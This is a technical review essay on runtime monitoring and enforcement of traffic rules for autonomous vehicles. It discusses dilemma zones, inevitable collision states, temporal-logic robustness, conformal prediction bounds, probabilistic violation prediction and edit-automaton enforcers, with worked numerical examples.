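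Aniculaesei and Elhajji built a monitor for cars approaching a traffic light that may turn amber. It calculates the car's stopping distance and the distance the car can cover during amber, and compares both with the distance to the line, which it measures with a camera and lidar. If the light turns amber when the car is close enough to pass, the car drives on. If the car is far away, it starts braking gently when it reaches the stopping distance. In the dilemma zone, where the car can neither pass during amber nor stop gently before the line, it makes an emergency stop. The software is an enforcer as well as a monitor because it changes how the car drives.

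Their definition of the dilemma zone is stricter than the one in the example because the car must clear the junction before the light turns red, not just enter it. With a junction 20 m across and a car 5 m long, the maximum distance for driving on would fall from 100 to 75 m, and the zone would grow from 17 to 42 m.

In 100 simulated runs, the car approached a red light at target speeds of 30, 50 and 70 km/h. The monitor reacted within 40 to 65 milliseconds, and the car never ran the light. Aniculaesei and Elhajji describe no run in which the light changed while the car was in the dilemma zone, so the results are little evidence of how the monitor performs in the case it was designed for. The monitor also recognised traffic lights only up to 76 m away, so at 90 km/h it would not have seen the light change at 110 m.

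The emergency stop is also a crude remedy. A car 110 m from the line that brakes at 8 m/s² stops after about 52 m, far short of the line, when 3.2 m/s² would have been enough. The rule for emergency braking also applies only at the time step when green turns to amber. Aniculaesei and Elhajji assume that the car detects this change reliably and leave unreliable detection to future work.

### A moving car cannot pause or undo

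Runtime enforcement began with computer programs, which an enforcer can pause. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) traces the methods from early enforcers, which halted a program before it could break a rule, to later ones, which could delete or insert actions or keep them in a buffer until it was safe to release them. A message can usually wait in a buffer without the situation getting worse, but a car keeps moving while its enforcer waits.

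Sarwar and colleagues use the example of a faulty cruise control that must keep the ego vehicle more than 10 m behind a car driving at a constant 50 km/h. The ego vehicle starts 95 m behind at 10 m/s. The cruise control commands it to accelerate at 1, 2 and 3 seconds, hold its speed at 6 seconds, and accelerate again at 9 seconds. The gap is far above 10 m at each command but eventually falls below 10 m.

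The enforcer delays the first acceleration slightly, ends the acceleration at 5.22 seconds, and suppresses the last command at 9 seconds, when the gap is 79 m. Suppressing that command is not enough, because the ego vehicle is approaching the car ahead at about 5.5 m/s, judging by the gaps reported for 6 and 9 seconds. At that rate, the gap would fall below 10 m in less than 13 seconds. So at 10.67 seconds the enforcer inserts a command to decelerate, which the cruise control never gave.

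If it had let the car accelerate at 9 seconds, at say 2 m/s², the gap would have fallen below 10 m within another 6 seconds. But the car can brake at no more than 3 m/s², so the last chance to prevent the violation would have passed about 4 seconds after the car began accelerating, when the gap was still about 41 m, four times the required minimum.

Robotics researchers call the corresponding situation in collision avoidance an inevitable collision state. *Inevitable collision states* (Fraichard and Asama, 2004) defines it as a state from which a collision eventually follows, whatever trajectory the robot takes. *A Short Paper about Motion Safety* (Fraichard, 2007) gives the example of a robot moving along a line towards a fixed obstacle. Once the robot is closer to the obstacle than its stopping distance, v²/(2a) for speed v and braking deceleration a, it can no longer avoid a collision.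 At a deceleration of 8 m/s², this distance is about 6 m at 10 m/s and 25 m at 20 m/s. The textbook section *The region of inevitable collision* also shows the region growing with the square of the speed.

A car that has passed its time-to-comply may not have broken the traffic rule yet, but it can no longer avoid breaking it without exceeding its limits.

### Other road users may not behave as predicted

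A stop line doesn't move, but in the priority scene the time-to-comply depends on where the software predicts the other car will be. If that car speeds up, the last chance to comply comes earlier than calculated and may already have passed.

In Fraichard's robot example, an obstacle approaching at speed w increases the forbidden distance from v²/(2a) to (v + w)²/(2a), because the robot has to stop and then back away at the obstacle's speed. If both are moving at 10 m/s and the robot brakes at 8 m/s², the distance is 25 m instead of about 6 m. A car on a road would have to swerve instead of reversing, but treating an oncoming vehicle as stationary is just as dangerous.

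Sometimes no correction can prevent a collision. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) gives the example of a vehicle that swerves so abruptly into the ego vehicle's path that every available trajectory ends in a collision. An enforcer can lower the risk by making the ego vehicle keep more distance beforehand, but the vehicle could not drive in traffic if it kept enough distance to allow for every conceivable swerve.

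The last chance to avoid a collision is easier to find after a drive than during it. *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (2024) looks for the moment when a collision became unavoidable by testing whether an evasive trajectory existed, given the recorded movements of all the other vehicles. The method assumes that those vehicles would have moved the same way if the car had taken evasive action. During a drive, the software must forecast their movements instead, so *Inevitable Collision States: a Probabilistic Perspective* builds the forecast's uncertainty into its definition of an inevitable collision state.

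Another response is to guarantee less. A robot with a limited view generally cannot rule out every collision among unknown moving objects, so *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments* guarantees only that the robot will be at rest if a collision happens. This seems a reasonable aim for a slow robot in a corridor, but a stationary car on a motorway is itself a hazard.

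Other drivers also react to the correction. Suppose the car in the dilemma zone brakes at 8 m/s² while another car follows 20 m behind, with both initially travelling at 25 m/s. If the driver behind takes 1 second to react and then brakes equally hard, the second car needs 25 m more than the first to stop, so it hits the first. Braking at 3.2 m/s² would leave that driver enough time to stop. An enforcer that checks only the red-light rule could still choose the harder stop.

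Other people's reactions can also hide a weakness in how a vehicle avoids collisions. Fraichard examined museum guide robots and an automated wheelchair that had operated in crowds without noticeable collision problems, even though their methods ignored the future movement of other objects or looked only a limited time ahead. He conjectured, admitting that this was provocative, that people had avoided the robots. Similarly, a car may have few collisions because other drivers braked in time when it did not.

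### The planner may undo the correction

An enforcer that changes only the planner's output does not change the planner's goals. The next plan starts from the corrected position and speed, but if the planner ignores stop signs, that plan will again be to drive through. In the simulator tests by Lin and colleagues, the planner took speed limits and traffic lights into account but not stop signs, and it kept producing plans to cross the stop line. The car completed its three-second wait only because the enforcer corrected one plan after another.

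Even if each correction is as small as possible, the total may be large. Suppose a planner commands a constant 10 m/s towards a stop line 50 m away, and the enforcer changes a command only when it has to. The enforcer does nothing for almost 44 m and then brakes at 8 m/s² for 1.25 seconds. If the total correction is measured as the square of the deceleration multiplied by its duration, it is 64 × 1.25 = 80. Braking at 1 m/s² from the beginning takes 10 seconds, and the total is only 1 × 10 = 10. Braking late makes the total eight times as large, even though making no change was the smallest possible correction at every moment before then.

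*Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) addresses this by adding up the cost of all corrections along the trajectory. The filter chooses each correction using a learned estimate of what later corrections will cost. The safety proof does not depend on the accuracy of that estimate, but it does require at least one permitted action in every state the filter treats as safe. Under that condition, a bad estimate can make the ride rougher but cannot make the car leave those states.

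### Objection: many rules need only a check of the current state

Much of the research on formal methods for driving doesn't use complicated temporal rules. Mehdipour and colleagues report that most of the papers they surveyed specify only a safety condition, such as keeping a minimum clearance from pedestrians at all times. More complicated rules can often be written the same way. For example, the three-second wait becomes a safety condition if the state includes a timer.

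The current state can also contain enough information about the future to judge whether an action is safe. The safe-distance formula uses only the present gap and speeds, but it is derived from a complete braking sequence for both cars. When one car follows another in a lane, checking the current state works well if the assumed reaction time and braking are right.

In principle, the same approach works for other rules. Software can calculate the winning region, which is the set of situations from which the car can keep the rule whatever happens around it, within assumed limits. It then allows only actions that keep the car inside that region. For the amber light, it would prevent the car from being 110 m from a green light at 25 m/s.

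The objection is therefore right about what an enforcer has to check while driving, but someone must first work out which states are safe, and that requires reasoning about sequences of actions. This takes one line of algebra for two cars in one lane, but is much harder at a junction where several road users may each go several ways. Some rules also depend on facts that cannot yet be measured, such as whether a car on the access ramp will join the motorway. When the check rejects an action, the car still needs an alternative, which at a stop sign is a sequence of braking, waiting and setting off.

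### Objection: fast replanning lets small corrections add up

A car that replans every 0.2 seconds can correct itself five times a second, which can be enough when a problem develops slowly. After the cut-in described earlier, the car restored a safe gap by braking gently for a little over 2.5 seconds. Thirteen successive plans could do this, each adding 0.2 seconds of braking.

Step-by-step corrections can provably keep a robot safe. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) describes a filter that always stores a complete sequence of safe commands. To intervene, the filter applies the first command and moves the rest forward by one step. The sequence ends in a state from which the robot can remain safe, which in one experiment means standing still. If the filter has a safe sequence at the start, it therefore has one at every later step. This guarantee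 supports fast correction only for an enforcer that already has a whole safe sequence in reserve, not for one that considers a single command at a time.

The stored sequence must also stay safe when the car receives new information. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) describes a filter that recalculates after each sensor update, and notes that safety in the current snapshot does not guarantee a feasible solution after the next update. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a van can make both the plan and the stored alternative unsafe.

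Frequent replanning does not make the plans longer. At 25 m/s, a 3-second plan reaches 75 m. A checker that examines only the plan therefore first detects a stop line when the car is 42 m past the last point from which it could have stopped at 3 m/s². Even with a hundred plans a second, the checker would detect the line too late. Fraichard argues that a robot among moving objects should, in general, consider an unlimited future. If all obstacles are stationary, the robot only needs to look ahead for the time it takes to stop. For the car in the amber example, this is almost 9 seconds, longer than the 6.4-second plans of Alpamayo-R1.

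Replanning also helps only if the planner responds to the danger. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ReactBench-AD* with six recent learned planners. They inserted a pedestrian or a stationary car into real camera images, at the point the ego vehicle would reach 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds later, and compared each planner's trajectory with its trajectory for the original images. Most planners hardly reacted. Even in the best case, which was Alpamayo 1.5 with a standing pedestrian 2 seconds ahead, 62% of the planned trajectories were still unsafe. Both Alpamayo models often identified the pedestrian in their written reasoning but mostly failed to adjust their trajectories.

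Each of these tests used a single plan, so they do not show what the planners would have done over several cycles. But at 40 km/h, the highest speed tested, full braking has to begin at least 0.7 seconds before the car would reach the pedestrian. That leaves 1.3 of the 2 seconds, enough for only about six plans at 0.2 seconds each. If an obstacle is only 0.5 seconds ahead, a car travelling faster than 29 km/h cannot stop in time even if it brakes immediately at 8 m/s².

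The planners' weak reactions may be easier to overcome than the physical limits. Theodoridis and colleagues gave only one of the six planners, ReCogDrive, brief additional training on edited scenes. It then braked much better, including for unfamiliar objects and in unedited scenes.

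## Judging a manoeuvre before it is finished

To prevent a violation, an enforcer has to judge a manoeuvre while the car is still carrying it out, when only the part of the trace already driven is known. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) describes how a monitor usually deals with this. The monitor checks whether every continuation of the known part would satisfy the rule, or every one would violate it. If neither is the case, the verdict is inconclusive.

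### Satisfied, violated or undecided

The table applies this to the stop-sign rule, for a single crossing of one line and a required halt of 3 seconds.

| What the car has done so far | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| braked to 10 m before the line | undecided | it may stop and wait, or drive through |
| stood behind the line for 2 seconds | undecided | it may wait one more second, or set off |
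| stood behind the line for 3 seconds | satisfied | crossing at any later time complies |
| crossed after standing for 2 seconds | violated | no later action can supply the missing second |

The full rule begins with "always", and the car may come to another stop sign, so the monitor can't report "satisfied" before the drive ends. Until then, the verdict for a car that obeys the rule stays "undecided".

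An enforcer has to act while the verdict is still "undecided", because the last chance to prevent a violation comes before the violation. In pure logic, the verdict is undecided even for a car 2 m from the line at 7 m/s, because the car would comply if it stopped instantly. A monitor that checks only continuations the car can physically drive would report the violation slightly earlier, but by then the car can no longer prevent it.

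A planned trajectory raises the same problem, since the software needs a convention for the time after the last waypoint. Lin and colleagues use the common weak reading of "always", which counts the missing time steps as compliant. A 3-second plan passes this check even if it ends with the car 5 m before a stop line and travelling at 15 m/s, too fast to stop in time. A strong reading counts every unfinished duty as a violation, so it would reject a plan that ends 2 seconds into a correct 3-second wait.

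### Robustness

"Undecided" covers both a car that is braking comfortably and one that is about to cross the line. Robustness distinguishes them by the size of the margin. For a single predicate, robustness is the value of the predicate's function, and for larger formulas, the software combines these values.

| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| ¬φ | minus the robustness of φ |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of the two values |
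| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of the two values |
| G[a,b] φ | the smallest value of φ in the window |
| F[a,b] φ | the largest value of φ in the window |
| φ U[a,b] ψ | for each time in the window, the smaller of ψ's value then and φ's lowest value up to then; the result is the largest of these |

Suppose the rule G[0,4] (speed ≤ 13.9) requires a car to stay at or below 13.9 m/s from second 0 to second 4. The car's speed, measured once a second, is 12.0, 13.1, 13.6, 14.2 and 13.0 m/s, so its margins under the limit are 1.9, 0.8, 0.3, −0.3 and 0.9 m/s. The robustness is the smallest of these margins, −0.3, which means the car broke the rule by 0.3 m/s.

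For "eventually", take F[0,3] (speed < 0.5) and a car that slows from 4.0 to 2.5, 1.2 and 0.3 m/s. The margins are −3.5, −2.0, −0.7 and 0.2 m/s. The largest is 0.2, so the car meets the deadline, at 0.2 m/s below the speed threshold.

Zapridou, Bartocci and Katsaros, in *Runtime Verification of Autonomous Driving Systems in CARLA*, used robustness to tune a cruise control in the CARLA driving simulator. Their rule required the gap to the car ahead to exceed a calculated safe distance. With one group of controller settings, the car broke the rule by a clear margin for more than 15 simulated seconds while it waited at a red light. With another, the gap fell just short of the safe distance and recovered quickly, but a plain verdict would have been "violated" in both cases.

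The calculation is fast enough to run during a drive. *SENTIL* (2026) describes a monitor connected to Apollo in CARLA that took 2.1 milliseconds on average to detect a violation after a sensor measurement.

### Robustness intervals

If part of the window is still in the future, the monitor can calculate the lowest and highest robustness that the finished trace could have. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) attributes these bounds to a 2017 paper by Deshmukh and colleagues.

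In the speed-limit example, the smallest margin after three measurements is 0.3. Later measurements can lower this minimum but not raise it, so 0.3 is the upper end of the interval. If the car can accelerate at no more than 2 m/s², it could reach 17.6 m/s in the remaining 2 seconds, which gives a lower end of −3.7.

| Last measurement | Interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 13.6 m/s at 2 s | −3.7 to 0.3 | undecided |
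| 14.2 m/s at 3 s | −2.3 to −0.3 | violated |
| 13.0 m/s at 4 s | exactly −0.3 | violated |

An interval entirely below zero means "violated", one entirely above zero means "satisfied", and one that contains zero means "undecided". For "eventually", new measurements can only raise the lower end. In the other example, after the car has slowed to 2.5 m/s, the interval runs from −2.0 to 0.5. The score can never exceed 0.5 because the car's speed cannot fall below zero.

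An enforcer can use an interval to judge how much room is left, but the interval is often too wide to act on. If it runs from −3.7 to 0.3, for example, the manoeuvre could still either satisfy or violate the property.

### Where the score misleads

The minimum depends on a single moment. A car that drives at 14.2 m/s for the whole 5 seconds scores −0.3, the same as the car that did so for one measurement. If an enforcer corrects four of the five speeds, the score doesn't change, so the correction counts as no gain under the measure of gain per unit of interference described earlier. The minimum is right for deciding whether the car kept the rule, since a collision that lasts an instant is still a collision, but it is a poor guide to which correction to make.

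The robustness value also depends on the units. Suppose a rule joins a gap and a speed limit with "and", and the car has 2 m and 1 m/s to spare. The robustness is the smaller margin, 1, so the speed limit looks critical. In kilometres per hour the speed margin is 3.6, so the robustness becomes 2 and the gap looks critical. Only the sign is independent of the units. Zapridou and colleagues monitored a cruise-control requirement with this problem. It joins three conditions with "or": a speed difference below 1.5 m/s, a distance above a threshold, and whether the car is stopping for a signal. The monitor therefore takes the largest of a speed, a length and a truth value.

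Some conditions have a maximum possible score. A stationary car can score no higher than 0.5 on "speed < 0.5", while its margin over the safe distance may be 20 m. An enforcer that intervenes whenever the combined score falls below 1 would therefore intervene when a car is correctly waiting at a red light.

The obvious remedy, dividing each margin by a constant, leaves ordinary situations with scores close to zero, because the constant has to be large enough for rare extremes. *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates* (Lin, Li and Althoff, 2022) shows this weakness for the predicate "in the same lane", where the scores of 1,000 randomly chosen situations spanned only 0.47 on a scale from −1 to 1.

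### Filling in the future

A monitor can narrow the interval by assuming what will happen next. It adds the planned trajectory and the forecast to the recorded past, then evaluates the rule as if the trace were complete. This gives a single number, whose accuracy depends on how closely the plan and the forecast match what actually happens.

The recorded part of a manoeuvre is fact, but the rest is predicted, and there may be many predictions to compare. In *Runtime Verification under Split Past and Future*, Ulus (2026) therefore writes every rule as a pair of formulas. The past formula determines whether a duty applies now, and the future formula states what a continuation must do to fulfil it. For a school bus, the past formula could be "the car has stopped for this bus, and its signals have been active ever since", and the future formula could be "the car stands still until the signals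 are off", using the weak form of "until".

The monitor updates the past part once per time step, without rereading the whole history. It then checks the future part on each predicted trajectory and discards those that fail. Ulus uses the same software for both parts by reading each prediction backwards, from its last state to the present, which turns a future formula into a past one.

The software checks each state in tens to hundreds of nanoseconds, but Ulus notes that a planner may generate thousands of candidate trajectories with hundreds of states each. At 100 nanoseconds per state, checking 2,000 candidates of 200 states against one rule takes 40 milliseconds, a fifth of a 0.2-second replanning cycle. The paper describes the logic and the architecture but reports no driving experiment. It also does not address how likely each prediction is, so a trajectory passes or fails based on a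 predicted future that may not happen.

### Model predictive robustness

Lin, Li and Althoff replace the margin in metres or metres per second with a share of possible futures. Their software generates many trajectories that the ego vehicle could drive from its present state. It then counts how often, over all trajectories and time steps, the predicate keeps the truth value it has now. Finally, it rescales this share P with the lowest and highest shares found in a dataset:

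robustness = (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min) if the predicate is true now, and minus the same expression if it is false

The dataset has separate lower and upper limits for true and false predicates. When "keeps a safe distance" is true, its limits are about 0.20 and 1. If the car keeps a safe distance now and in 80% of the sampled futures, the robustness is (0.8 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.75. Every predicate is scored from −1 to 1, so units no longer matter. The score also reflects motion, so a car drifting towards the edge of its lane scores lower than one driving parallel to the edge at the same distance.

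The experiments used recorded traffic from German motorways, with 1,000 sampled trajectories of 1.5 seconds for each situation. Sampling this many trajectories is too slow during a drive, so a statistical model was trained to estimate the result from the current positions and speeds. The model took about 4 milliseconds per predicate.

Lin, Li and Althoff then used the score in a planner that weighed three rules (safe distance, no unnecessary braking, speed limit) against its other goals in 100 scenarios. With the new score, 88.23% of the planned trajectories were more robust than the human driver's, compared with 53.95% with the older margins. The gap is less impressive than it looks, because each percentage measures robustness by its own score. The average improvement over the human drivers was similar, at about 52% and 48%.

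The share measures how much freedom the car has before the predicate changes, not the probability of a violation. The software draws the final speeds evenly from a range of 17.25 m/s above and below the current speed, which includes manoeuvres that no planner would normally choose. This score is useful for choosing between corrections, and Lin and colleagues later used it to guide their search for repairs. The rules for "and" and "always" still take the minimum, so the result still depends on the one worst moment.

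### Error bounds from past forecasts

None of these scores shows how far the forecast can be trusted. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, answers this from experience. Lindemann and colleagues apply it to robustness in the following way:

1. For each of k past drives, calculate how much the forecast overstated the robustness that the car actually achieved.
2. Sort these k errors from smallest to largest.
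3. Choose an acceptable failure probability δ and take the error at position (k + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.
4. Subtract this error from the predicted robustness of the new drive.

The actual robustness is then at least as high as the result with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose there are 99 past drives and δ is 0.1, so the monitor subtracts the error at position 90, and suppose that error is 1.2 m. If the monitor predicts that the gap will exceed the safe distance by at least 2 m, it can guarantee a margin of at least 0.8 m with 90% confidence. If it predicts 1 m, the bound is −0.2 m, and the monitor cannot certify the plan.

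The method works with any forecasting network, because a poor one only produces a larger error to subtract. Higher confidence requires more data. 99% confidence requires at least 99 drives, and with exactly 99, the bound is the largest error among them. 99.99% confidence requires at least 9,999 drives.

The guarantee is an average over all drives, so a 90% bound may hold almost always on empty roads and far less often at busy junctions. It also requires the new drive to come from the same distribution as the old ones. A software update can break this condition. Waymo's August 2025 release changed how its cars predicted other road users' intentions, so errors recorded with the previous version would have been of little use for predicting the new version's errors. An enforcer can also break the condition, because its corrections change how the car drives.

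*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to such cases, provided that there is a known limit on how much the new conditions differ from the old ones. For example, if no event's probability changes by more than 5 percentage points, a bound calibrated to hold with 95% probability still holds with at least 90%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this limit is often not known exactly in advance. They tested the method on simulated drone swarms.

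### When the predicates come from a camera

The discussion so far has assumed that the record of the past is correct. But a car infers whether a gap is safe from images and other sensor data, and the inference can be wrong. Hoxha and colleagues use conformal prediction to bound this error. Their monitor takes only images as input. It estimates a rule's robustness over the last few moments, meaning the margin by which the rule was satisfied or violated, and subtracts an allowance based on its past errors.

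Two designs were tested on recorded scenes from Waymo's public dataset, with 50,000 scenes used for training, 1,066 for calibration and 567 for the test. Each scene lasts 8.8 seconds, with ten time steps a second. One design, a "rolling" monitor, estimates the margins at each time step, stores them, and then applies the minimum and maximum rules. The other is a network that estimates the robustness of the whole window at once.

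Longer windows hurt the rolling monitor more, because its allowance has to cover the worst error at any stored step. For clearance in front of the car over the last 1.6 seconds, every time step was safe, but the rolling monitor certified 74.4% of them as safe and the whole-window monitor certified 85.5%.

Another condition in the same test shows that a monitor with a 90% guarantee can still miss many violations when violations are rare. The cars violated this condition only 4% of the time, and the whole-window monitor certified 31.9% of those time steps as safe. The guarantee still held because there were so few violations. Of all the time steps the monitor certified as safe, 98.5% were safe. When Hoxha and colleagues calibrated the monitor so that the bound had to hold at every moment of a scene at once, it certified no violations as safe, but the share of time steps it certified fell from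 85% to 52%.

The test used small bird's-eye images drawn from recorded positions, not camera footage. The images contained no glare and no bus hidden behind a truck. The bounds cover only the kinds of error that occur in the calibration data, so they don't account for a car failing to recognise a school bus in a way that never occurred there.

Some conditions are hard to express as a distance or a speed. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines them by example. A neural network converts each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and similar scenes produce similar lists. A predicate is true if the current embedding is close enough to that of a reference image.

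In an example from Kapoor and colleagues, a robot's gripper must never hold an object. The maximum allowed distance from the reference images is 0.409, and the distances in four successive images are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The margin falls from 0.082 in the first image to −0.018 in the last, where the gripper has grasped the object. Reference images of buses with extended stop arms could define a traffic predicate in the same way, but Kapoor and colleagues tested robots, not cars.

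### Predicting the probability of a violation

In *PROBGUARD*, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a future violation directly. Their monitor, ProbGuard, describes each moment by a few yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the light is red and whether the car has stopped. It counts how often each combination of answers follows another in recorded drives. These counts give the transition probabilities of a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one.

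A Markov chain has no memory of how long a duty has been pending, so ProbGuard adds a countdown that starts when the duty begins. If the car fulfils the duty in time, the countdown resets. If the countdown runs out, the model enters a permanent "violation" state. The monitor calculates the probability of never reaching that state and raises an alarm when this probability falls below a threshold θ.

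Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested this with Apollo in simulated scenarios designed to provoke violations. The table shows how many seconds before the violation the warning came, on average, and below that, the rate of false alarms on safe drives from six other scenarios.

| Rule | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| stop for a yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| stop for a red light, scenario A | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 |
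| stop for a red light, scenario B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 |
| stop for a red light, scenario C | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 |
| no collision, scenario A | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 |
| no collision, scenario B | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 |
| yield in a traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| **False alarms on safe drives** | 0% | 75% | 100% |

ProbGuard warned before every violation, and at the lowest threshold it raised no false alarms. But three of those seven warnings came less than a second ahead. At 50 km/h, a car needs 1.7 seconds to stop with full braking, so a 0.34-second warning would be too short to prevent a collision by braking. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at a threshold where every safe drive also set off the alarm, so the alarm did not distinguish safe drives from unsafe ones. About 10 of the 15.84 seconds of warning for the yellow light come from the deadline that the formula allows.

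The probabilities are rough because Wang, Poskitt and colleagues used only 30 recorded drives per scenario. By their own analysis, they needed 185 to 1,016 to estimate a probability to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. They attribute the false alarms mainly to the strict thresholds and partly to estimation errors. The choice of scenarios probably contributed too, since a model learned from drives full of violations will overestimate the risk in ordinary traffic. More drives won't correct errors that arise because the yes-or-no conditions omit something important, such as how fast a pedestrian is approaching.

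The calculation takes about 100 milliseconds, half of a 0.2-second replanning cycle. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues suggest running it only once every ten control cycles. But a probability has the same meaning for every rule, whereas REDriver sets its thresholds on robustness and so has to compare speeds with distances.

### Late warnings and false alarms

Every method here has a setting that gives earlier warnings but more false alarms when made stricter: θ in ProbGuard, δ in conformal prediction, or the minimum robustness below which an enforcer acts. Better forecasts improve both, but no setting removes the trade-off, because drives that will end in a violation often look the same early in a manoeuvre as drives that won't.

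A car that checks five plans a second makes 18,000 checks an hour, so even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per check means 18 needless interventions an hour. The enforcer could wait until three successive checks give the same result, which would remove many isolated errors. With a cycle of 0.2 seconds, the second and third checks add a delay of 0.4 seconds, in which a car at 25 m/s travels 10 m. In the priority scene described earlier, the car had only 1 second from the start of the plan to begin its correction.

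How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what the car does in response. On the approach to the green light at 90 km/h, an early alarm causes 2 seconds of gentle braking, from 25 to 21 m/s, which barely affects the passengers if the light stays green. A false alarm that triggers full braking with another car 20 m behind can cause the collision the monitor was supposed to prevent. An enforcer can therefore set a low threshold of evidence for mild corrections and a much higher one for an emergency stop.

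## What a runtime enforcer can change: commands, plans or planner settings

When a monitor predicts a violation, an enforcer has to change something to prevent it. The rules it can enforce depend on what it can change. The theory comes from work on ordinary computer programs.

### Halting a program

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) analyses enforcers that watch a program's steps and terminate the program when its next step would break a rule. It expresses the rules as security automata, which consist of states and arrows between them, each arrow labelled with the steps it permits. One example forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The automaton starts in the state "no file read" and moves to "file read" when the program first reads a file. No arrow from "file read" permits sending, so the enforcer terminates the program if it tries to send a message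 in that state.

An enforcer that only blocks actions can guarantee nothing beyond safety properties. Schneider showed that this is because the enforcer has no information about the program's future steps. It cannot let the program break a rule temporarily and rely on a later step to correct the violation, because the program might end first. In Schneider's example of a paid service, the enforcer can prevent a provider who has taken payment from doing anything except deliver the service, but it cannot make the provider deliver.

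There are also safety properties that halting a program cannot enforce. Schneider's example is a rule that no user may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. Time keeps passing after the enforcer halts the program, so the wait can still exceed the limit. If the rule counts program steps instead of seconds, halting works, because a halted program takes no steps.

Traffic rules include deadlines. When another car cuts in, the autonomous vehicle has 3 seconds to restore a safe gap, and halting the planner only makes the vehicle more likely to miss that deadline. The enforcer can observe the cut-in, the passing of time and a light turning red, but cannot prevent any of them.

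### Suppressing, inserting and holding back

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies a stronger enforcer, the edit automaton, which can suppress a step that the program attempts and insert a step that the program did not request. It can therefore also delay steps. The program continues as if each step had been carried out, while the enforcer holds the steps back until the whole sequence is known to be legal and then releases all of them. Databases handle transactions in a similar way.

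By holding steps back, an enforcer can enforce some rules that are not safety properties, such as a rule that a program that does anything must eventually record an audit. The enforcer withholds every step until the program records the audit. If the program never records it, none of its steps take effect, so the rule still holds.

Ligatti and colleagues require two things of an enforcer. If σ is the sequence of steps that the program attempts, E(σ) the sequence that the enforcer lets through, and φ the rule, then in the simplest version:

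- soundness: E(σ) satisfies φ for every σ
- transparency: if σ satisfies φ, then E(σ) = σ

Soundness alone would allow an enforcer that keeps the car parked forever. Transparency rules this out by requiring the enforcer to leave lawful driving unchanged. Transparency does not specify how to correct unlawful driving, so researchers also require the smallest change, for example by using REDriver's ratio of gained compliance to interference.

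For systems that run in step with their surroundings, Sarwar and colleagues also require the enforcer to respond to each command immediately and not take back anything it has already released.

Because a car must respond immediately, an enforcer usually can't hold commands back. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails for actions whose effect depends on when they happen. This includes nearly every command to a moving car, because the car keeps moving while the enforcer waits. Halting the software also fails because the car keeps moving. In the model that Sarwar and colleagues use, suppressing a command makes the previous one continue, so suppressing "decelerate" could leave the car accelerating.

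Suppressing commands works much better when the car is standing still. While a car waits behind a school bus, an enforcer can suppress the command to set off for as long as the bus's signals are active. That would have been enough for the Waymo cars that stopped and then drove on too early. For the cars that never stopped, an enforcer would have had to insert a brake command that the planner had not issued.

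### A cruise control corrected between clock ticks

The cruise-control example described earlier combines delaying, suppressing and inserting. Sarwar and colleagues built its enforcer using a hybrid automaton. Like a security automaton, it has states and arrows, but each state is a driving mode with equations for how speed and distance change over time. Each mode has an invariant, a condition that must hold while the car is in that mode, and each arrow has a guard, a condition for switching modes.

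The automaton is stricter than the rule, which only requires the gap to stay above 10 m. It lets the ego vehicle accelerate only while the gap exceeds 100 m, and makes the vehicle slow down once the gap falls below 70 m. The faulty controller can issue one command at each one-second tick of its clock.

| Time (s) | Controller's command | Gap (m) | Speed (m/s) | Enforcer's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
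| 1.0 | accelerate | 98.9 | 10.0 | holds the command back |
| 1.29 | none | 100.0 | 10.0 | releases "accelerate" |
| 3.0 | accelerate | 104.7 | 12.7 | passes it on, as at 2.0 s |
| 5.22 | none | 100.0 | 19.4 | inserts "cruise" |
| 6.0 | cruise | 95.6 | 19.4 | passes it on |
| 9.0 | accelerate | 79.2 | 19.4 | suppresses the command |
| 10.67 | none | 70.0 | 19.4 | inserts "decelerate" |

At 1.0 seconds, the gap is slightly too small to allow acceleration. But the ego vehicle is slower than the car ahead, so the gap grows by 3.9 m every second. It passes 100 m after another 0.29 seconds, and the enforcer releases the command. The delay does no harm here because the gap widens in the meantime.

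By 5.22 seconds, the ego vehicle is the faster of the two, and the gap has shrunk to 100 m again. The controller's next command is not due until 6.0 seconds, so the enforcer inserts "cruise" itself, and the controller's later "cruise" has no effect.

The enforcer initially treats the command at 9.0 seconds like the one at 1.0. It commands the car to continue as before and keeps the new command pending. This time the gap is shrinking, so the guard for acceleration never becomes true. When the gap reaches 70 m, the car can no longer stay in cruise mode, so the enforcer drops the pending acceleration and picks an allowed command, "decelerate".

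Three of these corrections fall between ticks. An enforcer that could act only at ticks would have had to end the acceleration either at 5.0 seconds, sooner than necessary, or at 6.0 seconds, when the gap would have been about 95 m and the speed 21.7 m/s. Five metres hardly matter here, but they do at a stop line. A car at 25 m/s travels 25 m in a 1-second tick and 5 m in a 0.2-second tick, so an enforcer tied to the ticks has to brake that much earlier to be safe.

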